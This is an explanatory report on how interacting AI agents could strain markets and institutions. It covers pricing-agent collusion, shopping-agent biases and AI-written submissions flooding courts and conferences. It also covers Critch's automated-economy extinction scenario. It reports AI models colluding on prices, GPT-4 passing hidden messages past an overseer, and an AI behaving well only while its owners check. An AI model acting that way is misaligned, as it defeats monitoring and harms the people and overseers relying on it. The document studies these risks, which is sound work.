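These stations used simpler programs than today's language models. Firms are now starting to use generative AI for pricing too, and Fish and colleagues name Delta, Virgin Atlantic and the Chinese second-hand marketplace Xianyu as examples. They also cite research finding that firms that adopted AI pricing increased their markups faster than other firms. AI can also raise markups by working out how much each customer is willing to pay, so this finding isn't proof of collusion.

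Collusion between trading algorithms could do a different kind of damage by making share prices less accurate. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2024), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, found that speculators using Q-learning can keep their profits above the competitive level. A speculator who knows that a share is underpriced profits by buying it, but buying pushes the price up. Several informed speculators can earn more if they all buy cautiously, and the price then takes longer to reflect what they know. Companies and lenders that use share prices to decide where to invest would have worse information, so the harm would reach people who never trade with these speculators.

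### The RealPage case

Competition law can deal with some algorithmic pricing. In August 2024 the US Justice Department and eight states sued RealPage, a company whose software recommends rents to landlords. They argued that the software used confidential data from competing landlords and so helped them raise rents together. RealPage denied wrongdoing.

The Justice Department and RealPage announced a settlement in November 2025. RealPage paid no fine and admitted no wrongdoing, but it agreed to stop using competitors' confidential data when recommending rents. It can still train its models on such data once the data is at least a year old. It also agreed to change features that limited rent cuts and to accept a court-appointed monitor.

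The authorities had a case against RealPage because competing landlords had given it their confidential data. The agents in Fish and colleagues' experiments saw only prices that any competitor could see. Antitrust law generally requires an agreement, as *Who Leads and Who Collects* points out, and those agents had none. A settlement like RealPage's would therefore not stop landlords from each using their own language model to set rents from public listings.

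Governments could close this gap by making firms responsible for what their pricing agents do. Fish and colleagues quote a May 2026 speech in which Daniel Glad, a senior antitrust official at the Justice Department, said that "'The model did it' is not compliance". Regulators could also run commercial pricing agents against one another in simulated markets and look for prices that stay above the competitive level. They would need to test many combinations of agents and instructions, since small changes in either can alter the result.

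### When agents do the shopping

Agents can also make markets work worse by buying badly. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built largely at Microsoft, in which AI agents represent both customers and businesses. A typical customer wants a particular Mexican dish from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The customer's agent searches for restaurants, questions their agents, compares offers and pays. The customer values a meal at twice its average price if it meets every requirement, and at nothing otherwise.

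Agents did much better with good search results. When the market gave each agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible outcome for customers. Agents did worse when they had to find restaurants themselves, but the leading models still did better than a buyer who simply picked the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes.

Longer lists of restaurants led to worse choices. When the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, the benefit to customers fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they could choose from. All the models tended to accept the first offer they received, which gave fast responses an advantage of 10 to 30 times over better offers. If an agent is ten times as likely to take the first of two offers as the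 second, the faster seller gets 91% of the sales, and if it is thirty times as likely, the faster seller gets 97%.

In a market like that, a restaurant would gain more from a faster computer than from better food or lower prices. Prices would also carry less of the information that Hayek valued, because agents would accept a quick offer over a better one. But the models are from 2025, and the bias looks easy to correct. A developer could make the agent wait for several offers and then compare them.

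Developers' incentive to make agents choose well depends partly on whether customers notice. MIT IDE's *How AI agents for commerce could shape future markets* points out that users cannot see whether an agent found the best offer or has an incentive to promote sponsored products. A person who gets an acceptable meal at an acceptable price may never learn that a better one was available, so competition between developers may do little to improve agents' choices.

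### Sharing a lake

Some resources have no price, and users have to agree on limits themselves. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin et al., 2024) tested whether language models can do this in a simulation called GovSim. In one version, five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately and at the same time, then see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. If fewer than 5 tons are left, the stock collapses permanently.

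The agents can each take 10 tons a month indefinitely, for a combined 600 tons a year. If each takes 12 tons instead, the stock at the start of the month falls from 100 tons to 80 and then to 40, and the agents catch the last fish in the third month. Their total catch for the year is then 160 tons, nearly three-quarters less than if each had taken 10 tons a month.

Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models on the lake and on similar problems with a pasture and a polluted river. Most models used up the resource within a month or two. The best, GPT-4o, made it last the full 12 months in 53% of runs. Communication between agents reduced overuse by 21%. When a newcomer instructed to maximise its own profit joined four established agents, GPT-4o's success rate fell to 33%. The test with the newcomer may be more realistic, because people who buy an agent will often want it to put their interests first.

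In *Cooperate or Collapse*, the failures came mainly from poor reasoning about the long-term effects of each catch, which suggests that stronger models would do better. Curvo and Dragomir (2025) support this in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*. They found that large models could sustain the resource without special help, and that strong models could lead weaker ones to behave more like them. Small models succeeded only when instructed to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did.

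More reasoning does not always produce more cooperation. *Corrupted by Reasoning*, a paper cited in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), reports that reasoning models "become free-riders in public goods games", in which players decide how much to pay into a fund that benefits everyone. There is little evidence on the newest models. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (August 2026) still ran GovSim on GPT-4.1 and other models well behind the current best. The agents in the original GovSim all have the same rights, as *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) notes, whereas real fisheries and rivers often have a few powerful users who can ignore the rest.

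Training AI agents to be more cooperative would help when they fish a shared lake but could do harm when they sell in a market. An agent that considers what would happen if everyone did the same has a good reason not to take two extra tons of fish, but a selling agent has an equally good reason not to cut its price, keeping prices high for buyers. An agent would have to recognise which situation it was in, and a selling agent's owner would profit if it wrongly cooperated with competing sellers.

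### Cheaper bargains

AI agents could also improve the way societies allocate resources. The economist Ronald Coase argued that people could settle many externalities by bargaining if bargaining cost nothing. Depending on who held the legal right, a neighbour could pay a factory owner to install a smoke filter, or the owner could pay the neighbour to accept the smoke. In practice, finding the other party, negotiating and enforcing a contract often cost more than the deal is worth. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Coasean Singularity?* that AI agents could dramatically reduce these costs and make possible markets that are too expensive to run today.

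Copyright licensing is an example of a market where AI agents might make small deals worthwhile. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (Jurcys and Fenwick, 2026) reports that AI companies and copyright owners had signed about 280 licensing deals by April 2026. Large publishers such as News Corp can afford to negotiate, but most individual creators cannot. Suppose a photograph is worth $5 to an AI company and its owner would accept $2. Both sides would gain from a deal, but not if a lawyer charges $500 to arrange it. If two agents could arrange it for a few cents, millions of such deals might become worthwhile.

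Low costs do not guarantee a deal, because each side gains by hiding what it would accept. Suppose a licence is worth $100 to a buyer, whose agent knows only that the seller's minimum is equally likely to be $20 or $80. An offer of $80 always succeeds and gains the buyer $20. An offer of $20 succeeds half the time and gains the buyer $80 when it does, for an average of $40. A well-designed agent therefore offers $20, and half the deals fail even though both sides could have gained from them. Making the agent more intelligent doesn't change this. Hammond and colleagues see more promise in ways for agents to prove private facts to each other, which may be easier for software than for people because others can inspect its code.

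Bargaining is also harder when many people share a benefit. If 10,000 neighbours would each pay $10 for cleaner air, a $50,000 filter is well worth buying. But paying for it is a prisoner's dilemma, and an agent acting faithfully for one neighbour would try to avoid contributing. When agents handle the negotiation, it is easier to propose a contract under which nobody pays unless enough people sign, but some neighbours would still hold out. So taxes and regulation would remain useful for many large externalities.

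The effort that transactions require can also protect people. Hammond and colleagues imagine an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest. Few people would make that many phone calls, but if agents make booking effortless, restaurants may fill up with reservations that nobody intends to keep. Restaurants could respond by charging deposits, which would restore some of the friction that agents had removed. Shahidi and colleagues list such congestion, along with prices that are deliberately hard to compare, among the drawbacks of agents, and leave open whether agents will improve welfare overall.

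### From overcharging to systemic failure

Most of the harms in these experiments would be ordinary inefficiency. If two petrol stations overcharge, drivers lose money, but the damage does not spread far, and a new competitor or a regulator can end it. If shopping agents accept poor offers, better software can fix the problem. Governments have dealt with cartels and misleading sales practices for more than a century without eliminating them, and economies have grown anyway.

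Overcharging would do much more harm if it spread to most markets at once. If every price rose by 22%, as prices did in the test with GPT-5.2, and wages stayed the same, workers' pay would buy 18% less. The extra money would go to the owners of firms, so demand could weaken as it might after mass layoffs. This would seriously harm a whole society, but it could happen only if nearly every market had few sellers, few new competitors and agents that behaved like those in the experiment. Governments would also have time to respond.

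Failures in essential networks could leave little time to respond. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) calls a risk systemic if its consequences can affect a large part of society. One of its examples is an electricity grid in which AI agents trade power. Supply and demand on a grid must match from moment to moment, so the agents' failure to agree can cause a blackout. Grid operators can limit this danger by keeping reserves and automatic safety controls outside the agents' reach. The paper's scenarios show how a failure might happen but not how likely it is.

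Weak supervision would make any of these problems harder to contain. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) explain in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that regulators usually hold a firm responsible because its staff understand and control what it does. With AI agents, that knowledge is divided among the developer of the model, the company that adapts it and the firm that uses it. Reed and colleagues also argue that after-the-fact checks become an ineffective way to manage risk. Late action against a cartel is still worthwhile because a court can order it to repay customers, but late action does much less good when a fishery has already collapsed.

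Testing agents one at a time would also miss much of the danger, because agents can collude even when each pursues its assigned goal, as *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) points out. Collusion matters outside markets too, because some plans for controlling advanced AI rely on one system to report another's misbehaviour, and they fail if the two cooperate. In experiments that Hammond and colleagues describe, GPT-4 passed hidden messages to another model without detection by an equally capable overseer 26% of the time, compared with 18% for GPT-3.5. Collusion could therefore weaken the defences against direct catastrophe, even if its effect on prices stayed small.

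## How cheap AI-written text strains collective decisions

Courts, journals, grant funds and public consultations, like the restaurants that agents could fill with unwanted bookings, accept more or less whatever people send them. This was manageable while writing took hours or days, because the effort limited how much people sent. It also discouraged some weak submissions, since few people will spend a week on an application they expect to fail. AI removes most of that effort, but judging what arrives still takes the time of people who are hard to replace.

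In February 2023, the science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* received about five times its usual number of submissions. It blamed language models for the surge and temporarily stopped accepting submissions. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, quote its editor, Neil Clarke, complaining that "we can't hear the people we're trying to listen to". They add that a magazine can hire more editors, whereas only Congress can create more permanent federal judgeships.

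### What effort used to reveal

Suppose a foundation awards ten grants of $10,000 each. Fifty people have strong projects and 500 have weak ones, and writing a proposal takes $1,000 worth of anyone's time. If only the people with strong projects apply, each has a 20% chance of a grant. That chance is worth $2,000, which is more than the time spent applying. Reviewers sometimes make mistakes, so a weak proposal would have a 1% chance, worth only $100. People with weak projects therefore don't apply, and reviewers don't have to reject them.

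If AI cuts the cost of writing a proposal to $50, everyone applies, because a 1% chance of a grant is worth more than that.

| | Writing costs $1,000 | Writing costs $50 |
|---|---|---|
| Strong proposals | 50 | 50 |
| Weak proposals | 0 | 500 |
| Reviewing time, at three hours each | 150 hours | 1,650 hours |
| Grants that go to weak projects | 0 | 5 |

The reviewers are as careful as before, but half the money now goes to weak projects. If they still have only 150 hours, they can spend about 16 minutes on each proposal and will make more mistakes. Those mistakes give weak proposals a better chance of funding, which attracts more of them.

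Each strong applicant loses only $50 on net, because halving their chance of a grant costs them $1,000 but they save $950 of writing time. The losses fall mainly on reviewers and the people the five missing projects would have helped. Each weak applicant gains $50 on average and uses up three hours of someone else's time, which makes the overload an externality.

In the economist Michael Spence's classic 1973 account of signalling, able people can produce the signal more easily than others. A good programmer, for example, can quickly write a letter that addresses the details of a job. AI weakens this kind of signal too, because it lets everyone write such a letter quickly.

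### Cover letters on Freelancer.com

The best evidence of this effect comes from a labour market. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied about 61,000 small coding jobs that employers advertised on Freelancer.com between January 2021 and July 2024. Workers applied with a price and a short written proposal. The researchers used a language model to score how well each proposal fitted the job, from 0 to 18, and click records to measure how long the worker spent on it.

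Before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, proposals gave employers useful information about workers. Workers who spent longer on their proposals scored higher, and higher scorers were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Employers favored well-fitted proposals, and one that scored a standard deviation above average improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26.

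In April 2023 the website introduced a tool that writes proposals. Proposals written with it averaged a score of 11.9, compared with 5.2 for proposals from before ChatGPT, and those that took longer to write scored lower. By 2024 a high score no longer predicted that a worker would finish the job well, and the value of a high score to a worker had fallen to about $15. The average number of applications per job rose from 29 to 63, while the number that employers seriously considered rose only from about 12 to 17.

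Galdin and Silbert could not directly observe the ability of hired workers, so they fitted a model to data from before ChatGPT and used it to simulate a market in which proposals contained no information about ability. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Without informative proposals, workers compete mainly on price, and more able workers tend to charge more. Reputation is a poor substitute because the visible facts about a worker explain only about 3% of the differences in ability.

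These changes in who gets hired do little harm to the market as a whole. In the simulation, workers' gains from the market fall by 4%, employers' gains rise slightly because wages fall, and total gains fall by 1%. In the real market, employers filled jobs only 3% less often after ChatGPT than before, and the completion rate fell by 1%, though AI may have helped weaker workers finish. The harm would probably be greater where a bad choice matters more than it does for a $150 website, such as when a university hires a professor or a city chooses a contractor.

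### A conference that doubled in size

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC) is a leading conference in theoretical computer science, and a committee of researchers chooses its papers. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, the committee changed the rules for the 2027 meeting because AI had made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems, even for authors who do not understand the problems or why they matter.

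The two previous STOC meetings each drew about 800 submissions. Submissions had already risen by 50% and 66% in a year at SODA and ITCS, which cover the same field, and had tripled to 60,000 at the machine-learning conference ICLR. The STOC committee expected between 1,200 and 1,600 papers, or perhaps many more without new rules, and its public list has 1,665. If three people review each paper, each of the 99 committee members would have about 50 reviews to do, compared with 24 for 800 papers, though outside reviewers take on some of the work.

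The committee capped submissions at five per author to limit volume. It also ended anonymity so that authors would have to stand behind their work. It made all submissions public, which gives authors a reason not to send in unfinished drafts and lets reviewers put a paper into an AI system without breaching confidentiality. Authors and reviewers may use AI if they disclose it.

The most unusual rule requires a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which an author explains the paper on camera. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, a paper without a video counts as withdrawn. Reviewers do not have to watch the videos, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor. The video is a signal of the kind Spence described, because an author who understands the proof can record a talk in an afternoon, while one who doesn't must first learn the subject. The rule also puts most of the work on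 authors, who decide how many papers to send, and little on reviewers.

But the video tests whether the author understands the paper, and that understanding is no longer a reliable guide to the paper's quality. A correct and important proof could fail because its author cannot explain it. The committee has a reason to accept that risk, because it wants STOC to be a place where researchers can question one another as well as a filter for the best results. Rival conferences face the same choice. In *FOCS community survey*, Rabani, Canetti and Servedio (2026) ask members of another leading theory conference which of its traditional goals should remain priorities, including selecting the top papers.

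The committee describes its rules as experiments, and their results are not yet known. Submissions doubled despite the cap, but nobody knows how many there would have been without it.

### Lawsuits without lawyers

A conference can change its rules within months, but federal courts cannot simply refuse to hear cases. People in the US may sue without a lawyer, and for about two decades those who did so brought around 11% of federal civil cases, excluding cases brought by prisoners. Shah and Levy found that this share reached 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. The rise was concentrated in cases that depend on a clear written account of what happened, such as civil rights and consumer credit disputes. There was essentially no rise in patent and securities cases, which need long expert work.

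These lawsuits also generate more paperwork. By the spring of 2025, the filings, orders and other entries from their first 180 days had risen by 158% per court compared with the years before ChatGPT. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) found that the average number of civil cases per quarter rose by only 2.9%. Cases from people without lawyers, which need extra help from judges, rose by 55%, from 4,152 to 6,423, while cases brought by lawyers fell slightly.

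The extent of AI's role in this is disputed. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that filings began rising in 2021, before ChatGPT, as household debts grew. It adds that federal agencies scaled back consumer protection and civil rights enforcement in 2025, leaving people to sue for themselves. It also casts doubt on the software that Shah and Levy used to detect AI-written text. That software found AI text in 1% of complaints (the documents that begin lawsuits) from 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026.

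The criticism of the software is only partly convincing. The software wrongly flagged one of 800 complaints from before ChatGPT, so it seldom mistakes ordinary legal writing for AI. It is more likely to miss AI text that someone has edited. The other explanations are harder to dismiss. About 35% of the recent cases without lawyers exceed the old number, but Cohen-Sasson, using a different method on two large categories of case, estimates that only about 10% of complaints show a clear AI style. Even if none of those people would have sued without AI, they would account for less than a third of the increase. The rest must come from AI help that leaves no trace in the text, or from causes such as debt. Neither study is presented as proof that AI caused the rise.

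AI seems to help people start lawsuits more than it helps them win. Among complaints that did not use a court's standard form, Cohen-Sasson found that those with a clear AI style had a median of 6.0 legal citations per 1,000 words, compared with 4.4 for the others. Courts dismissed 61% of the finished cases that began with an AI-style complaint, compared with 54% of the others. A well-cited complaint is now a less reliable sign to a judge that its writer knows the law.

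However, some of the new lawsuits are beneficial. If more people sue and the same fraction win, more people get what the law owes them. The effort of suing used to shut out people who had good claims but couldn't afford a lawyer, as well as deterring people with bad claims.

State courts, which handle nearly all American cases, may be changing faster. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* describes a Stanford report that found signs of AI writing in more than a third of this year's civil lawsuits, excluding debt collection cases, in two California counties. Lawyers wrote some of those, so the figure doesn't measure how many extra lawsuits AI has led to.

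### False majorities

A large volume of text can also mislead people about what others think. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its proposal to repeal rules that stopped internet providers from favouring some traffic. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. Broadband companies funded a campaign that produced millions of fake comments supporting repeal, and a single college student sent more than seven million opposing it. This happened before modern language models, and many of the fakes were easy to spot because they repeated the same text.

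In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) warn about networks of AI accounts that would be much harder to recognise. Each account could have its own personality, join a real community and adapt to the people there, while all of them worked towards one operator's goal. The danger is that people in many separate groups would see what looked like spontaneous agreement, which they call "synthetic consensus" in a passage that Newton quotes in *Malicious AI swarms could hijack democracy*.

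Agreement persuades people because they assume the others made up their minds independently. Suppose each person has a 60% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question that is otherwise a toss-up. If ten online accounts give the same answer and belong to ten people who decided independently, the odds that the answer is right are about 58 to 1. If one person runs all ten accounts, the odds are only 1.5 to 1. If that person is paid to give the answer, the accounts provide no evidence about whether it is right.

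So far this is mostly a forecast. In their essay *AI bot swarms threaten to undermine democracy*, Marcus, Schroeder and Kunst "foresee" coordinated swarms and contrast them with the simpler networks of automated accounts that already exist. The fake comments of 2017 show that people will manufacture public opinion when it is cheap, and language models can clearly write varied and convincing posts. Neither fact shows that swarms can change what a large population believes. They would have to compete for attention with real people and with one another, and survive the platforms' efforts to remove them.

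Elections are better protected than consultations, petitions and social media, because each registered voter gets only one ballot. A false majority online can affect an election only by changing how real people vote, or whether they vote. Even if fake comments deceive nobody, officials may come to assume that most comments are fake and ignore a genuine wave of protest. An official who dislikes the protest can also use fake comments as an excuse to ignore it. Whether officials believe fake comments or ignore real ones, the government could misjudge public opinion. That would be a serious harm, because governments need to know what people want in order to notice their mistakes, but there is no good evidence yet that it could bring down a whole political system.

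### AI as a mediator

AI can also help people find out what they agree on. The best-known experiments are in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), by Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They tested a system called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Members of a small group in Britain each wrote an opinion on a disputed political question. The system drafted several statements for the group, predicted how each member would rank them and put forward the ones likely to win the widest support. Members then criticised the leading statement, and the system revised it.

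The 5,734 people in the experiments preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. Agreement among group members also rose by about eight percentage points. The revised statements gave weight to the minority's objections instead of just repeating the majority's position. An online citizens' assembly of 200 people, chosen to resemble the British population, produced similar results.

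A 56% to 44% preference is modest, but a human mediator cannot work with thousands of groups at once. The experiments took place under favourable conditions, since every participant was a real person and nobody had much to gain by manipulating the result. The system also did not check facts, so a group could converge on a mistake.

A larger trial took place in early 2025 in Bowling Green, Kentucky. Nearly 8,000 people proposed about 4,000 ideas for the area's future and cast more than a million votes on them, and AI tools from Google's Jigsaw unit helped sort and summarise the results. Most of the ideas won broad support, but the trial had no comparison group, so it cannot show that AI increased agreement. It does show that a city can now process far more text than its staff could read.

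An AI mediator that can bring people together could also push them toward the outcome its owner prefers. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues tested AI chatbots on about 77,000 people in Britain. The methods that made the chatbots more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A group that uses an AI mediator therefore needs a way to check it, such as running the same opinions through a second system from another company.

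### Fees, caps, identity checks and AI reviewers

A fee can replace the cost that AI removed. In the foundation example, charging $60 raises the cost of applying to $110, which is more than a weak proposal's expected gain of $100. Weak applicants therefore drop out, and strong ones regain their 20% chance. The fee also shuts out anyone with a strong project who cannot afford $60, unless the foundation waives it for poor applicants.

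Fees work less well when people have a lot at stake. Suing in an American federal court costs $405, though people who cannot afford it can ask to file without paying in advance. Cohen-Sasson found that the share of people without lawyers who had such a waiver fell from 42% to 36% after ChatGPT appeared. Given the growth in cases, this implies that lawsuits without a waiver rose by about 70% and those with one by about 30%. Something other than the fee had evidently kept most of these people out of court. A fee high enough to deter them would also deter many people with good claims.

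Caps on submissions per person limit heavy submitters but do nothing about a thousand newcomers who each send one item. STOC's cap may also hurt students whose supervisor has already reached five papers. In the federal courts, about 79% of the complaints in a clear AI style came from people who had not appeared before in Cohen-Sasson's data, so restricting repeat filers would miss most of these complaints. Such restrictions suit extreme cases, such as that of a former lawyer in Florida who overwhelmed a trial court and was then barred by an appeal court from filing documents for himself in his own case (Hill, 2026, *Disbarred attorney 'flooded' court with AI filings, panel says*). In British Columbia, an appeal judge warned that courts "cannot provide an unlimited audience" to AI filings (Mach, 2026, *Courts ‘cannot provide an unlimited audience’ to AI filings*).

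Proof of identity is the most direct defence against false majorities, because it makes a thousand fake supporters much harder to create. It does not stop a real person from sending a hundred AI-written letters or selling the use of their name. It also excludes people without official documents and those with good reason to hide, such as an employee reporting on an employer. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a partial solution, in which an organisation issues digital proof that someone is a real person without revealing who they are. People would still have to trust that organisation. The computer science conference STOC now requires authors to give their names, which will probably disadvantage unknown researchers, because reviewers may take them less seriously than famous ones.

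AI reviewers address the cause of the overload, which is that text has become easy to write but still takes a lot of work to read. The safest uses leave the decision to people. STOC's *Experimental Program* offered AI feedback on 2026 papers before the deadline, so that researchers could correct mistakes before any reviewer saw their work. AI could also group thousands of similar comments so that officials read each argument once.

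The risks grow when the AI's opinion influences the outcome. Applicants can test drafts on the same model until it rates them highly, and the review then measures how well they tailored their drafts to the model. If many institutions use the same model, its mistakes would also recur in all of them, so a person with an unusual case might be turned down everywhere. In court, such a mistake can put or keep someone in prison. Route Fifty's *California judges are testing a new AI clerk* (2026) reports that two senior Los Angeles judges suggested using the tool for petitions in which prisoners argue that racial bias affected their conviction or sentence. Those prisoners would have difficulty noticing an error in an AI summary, especially if nobody tells them that a judge used one.

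Consultations could also stop treating volume as a sign of support. If a city invites 200 residents at random, as organisers of citizens' assemblies do, nobody can gain influence by writing more. But random selection leaves out almost everyone, so it could miss the one resident who knows that a bridge is unsafe. The city would still need a channel where anyone could send information, and it could judge each message by whether its facts are true and ignore how many people sent it.

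## Automated firms that trade without people

In the markets and institutions described so far, AI agents act for people, who still own the firms and consume what they make. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes how an economy might no longer need people as owners or consumers. Critch calls the result the "production web", a network of automated companies that supply one another with everything they need. His account is one of the few detailed attempts to explain how ordinary business competition could lead to human extinction.

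### From management software to extinction

The story begins with software that studies a company's cash flows and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can do nearly all their work, including supervising staff. Companies that keep human managers decide more slowly and fall behind, so they adopt it too.

Highly automated companies negotiate quickly and come to trade mostly with one another. They include firms in materials, property, construction and utilities, along with new manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. Together they can mine, build and power whatever they use. One develops software that does engineering, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years, machines replace nearly all the workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

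Regulators then lose track of these firms. Human-run banks are too slow for them, so they switch to digital currencies and leave no records that auditors can follow. Courts can do little, because American competition law mainly restricts conduct that harms consumers, and the firms' products are cheap and plentiful. Even the directors cannot tell whether the companies are "serving or merely appeasing humanity".

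By the time people agree that the firms' goals are incompatible with human survival, the facilities are well defended and people depend on them. The firms gradually use up or spoil things that people need and machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, until no people are left. Shortages of farmland and water are much more plausible than a shortage of oxygen. Burning all the world's known fossil fuels would use up only a few per cent of the oxygen in the air, and factories and solar farms could start competing with farmers for land long before oxygen ran low.

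*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a classification of large-scale risks from AI, retells the story with some changes. The firms learn their goals by imitating human business leaders and end up pursuing a mixture of profit, size, market share and status. Living standards rise in almost every country at first, so few people want to intervene. The ending is also less certain. At best, people shut the web down and endure decades of hardship, possibly including famine; at worst, they fight a war against the companies or die before they can organise a defence.

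### Why it may not matter who automates first

Critch wrote several versions of the story to show that the outcome does not depend on any one participant. He calls this a "robust agent-agnostic process". It tends to reach the same result even if someone interferes with one participant, and different participants can carry out each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and anyone can walk in front.

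| Version | What automates first | How banks and governments respond | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | Management | Firms abandon the banks, and auditors lose track | Extinction |
| 1b | Engineering | The same | Extinction |
| 1c | Management | Banks automate. Governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules boom and others follow them | Extinction |
| 1d | Deal-making, by programs that belong to no ordinary company | Governments act slowly, because the programs give people free houses | Extinction, and much sooner |

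In these stories, competition keeps automation going because faster firms, banks and countries take business from any that slow down. Making one company's AI safer would therefore change little. Critch recommends reducing the competitive pressure and making all the systems strongly averse to displacing people.

The versions illustrate this idea but cannot test it, since Critch chose how each one ends. None of them includes a large country that limits automation and stays rich and powerful. Whether the process is robust depends on how much a cautious firm or country would lose, which the stories do not show.

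A reviewer on the forum where the post appeared objected that nearly all the versions assume much of the economy quickly adopts whatever is most efficient. Large companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers may turn against automated firms. The objection is especially strong for the industries the web needs. Many utilities are regulated monopolies, and builders and mines need permits, so competitors cannot simply drive them out of business. These obstacles might only delay the process, but a delay of decades would give governments far more time to respond than the few years in the story.

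### The ascended economy

The blogger Scott Alexander described a similar economy five years earlier in *Ascended Economy?* (2016). He starts with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its workers want to support their families, its chief executive wants a yacht, and a mother buys the car to take her child to football. The company replaces the inventor, workers and chief executive with machines, and each change is profitable. Then an automated fund buys the shares, and the batteries go into lorries that carry raw materials to other automated companies. If this happened everywhere, the economy could keep growing without benefiting anyone.

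Alexander thought companies could come to trade without people only by accident. The first companies have to sell to people, the next ones sell to companies that sell to people, and every chain of shareholders seems to end with a human being. A mine and a factory might trade steel for mining robots forever, but nobody has a reason to pay for setting them up. As a real example of an accidental loop, he cites two pricing programs that reacted to each other until a book about fly genetics was priced at more than $20 million. That loop only changed a number on a website, which is much easier than keeping a mine running.

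Alexander was more concerned that small errors might add up. Suppose 100 companies stand between a mine and the final customer, and each passes on 99% of what its buyer wanted. Only 37% of what the customer wanted reaches the mine, unless someone along the chain notices and corrects the errors. Alexander did not expect this future, because he thought superintelligent AI would probably emerge in a laboratory before anyone could build such an economy.

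### Would obedient AI prevent it?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made the main objection in the comments on Critch's post. He argued that a company whose AI serves its shareholders can still automate as fully as its rivals, trade in the same network and produce as cheaply. Competition forces the company to be efficient, but its owners can still spend the proceeds on food, land and protection. If water ran short, an AI that served its owners would work as hard to secure water as to build factories. Christiano concluded that the story is dangerous only to the extent that the firms' AI fails to act on what the owners want, which is a failure of alignment.

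Critch replied that competition can gradually weaken alignment. At first, a company's automated chief executive meets the board regularly to check that it is doing what the directors want. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to carry on without them, even if it warns that its decisions will suit the directors less well. The boards are in a prisoner's dilemma, because each wishes the others would keep the meetings, but any company that kept them on its own would be at a disadvantage. Competition law makes it hard for the boards to agree on a common rule. Christiano answered that an AI that behaves well only when its owners can check, while understanding that its actions will kill them, is a central example of misalignment.

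Critch and Christiano disagree partly about words, since Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree and Christiano applies the term more strictly. The rest of the disagreement depends on how much work and delay it takes to check that an AI does what its owners want. If a small team can check this in a couple of days, skipping the check saves too little to determine which companies survive. If the check takes months of work, the AI was probably never close to what its owners wanted. Critch's argument is strongest where the delay hurts a company more than the work does, as in a market where deals close in seconds. Even there, a company could review its deals afterwards, and shareholders would notice if their dividends stopped.

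Critch also argued that firms with no purpose except growth would outcompete those that spend money on human ends. Christiano thought this would happen very slowly. Suppose a group of people owns 10% of the world's wealth and reinvests a share s of its income, while the rest of the economy reinvests 99%. If everyone earns the same return, the group's wealth grows by a factor of G^(s/0.99) in the time the rest of the world's wealth grows by a factor of G. The table shows the result for G = 10,000.

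| Share of income the group reinvests | Growth in its wealth | Its final share of world wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 6,900-fold | 7.1% |
| 80% | 1,700-fold | 1.9% |
| 50% | 105-fold | 0.12% |

Christiano's own example compared 95% with 99%. He estimated that the group's share would fall by half, but with equal returns it falls by less than a third. The group becomes enormously richer in every row and would then need only a tiny part of its income to live well.

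But the supply of land does not grow with the economy. If land prices rose in proportion to total wealth, the group in the last row could afford only about 1% as much land as before. People who spent heavily could therefore lose farmland to automated firms even if the economy was booming and nobody broke a law. Governments could prevent this by reserving land or redistributing income. Christiano pointed out that taxes typically transfer far more from high savers to low savers than this kind of competition transfers the other way.

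### Loyal firms and harmful owners

Even perfectly obedient AI could cause harm, because a company can serve its owners while harming other people. Suppose pollution adds $1 million to a company's profits and does $5 million of harm, spread evenly over a million people. If all of them own equal shares in the company, each gains $1 and loses $5, so an AI that served them well would not pollute. If only 1,000 of them do, each owner gains $1,000 and loses $5, and the AI might pollute with their approval.

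Critch's later version of the danger depends on owners of this kind. *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech* describes a scenario in which AI obeys its users completely and humanity still goes extinct, because some of those users accept its replacement. One reader replied that most economic and political power belongs to people who would strongly oppose extinction. The reader thought the difficulty would be getting these people to agree that extinction was coming and how to stop it, and that AI could help with both.

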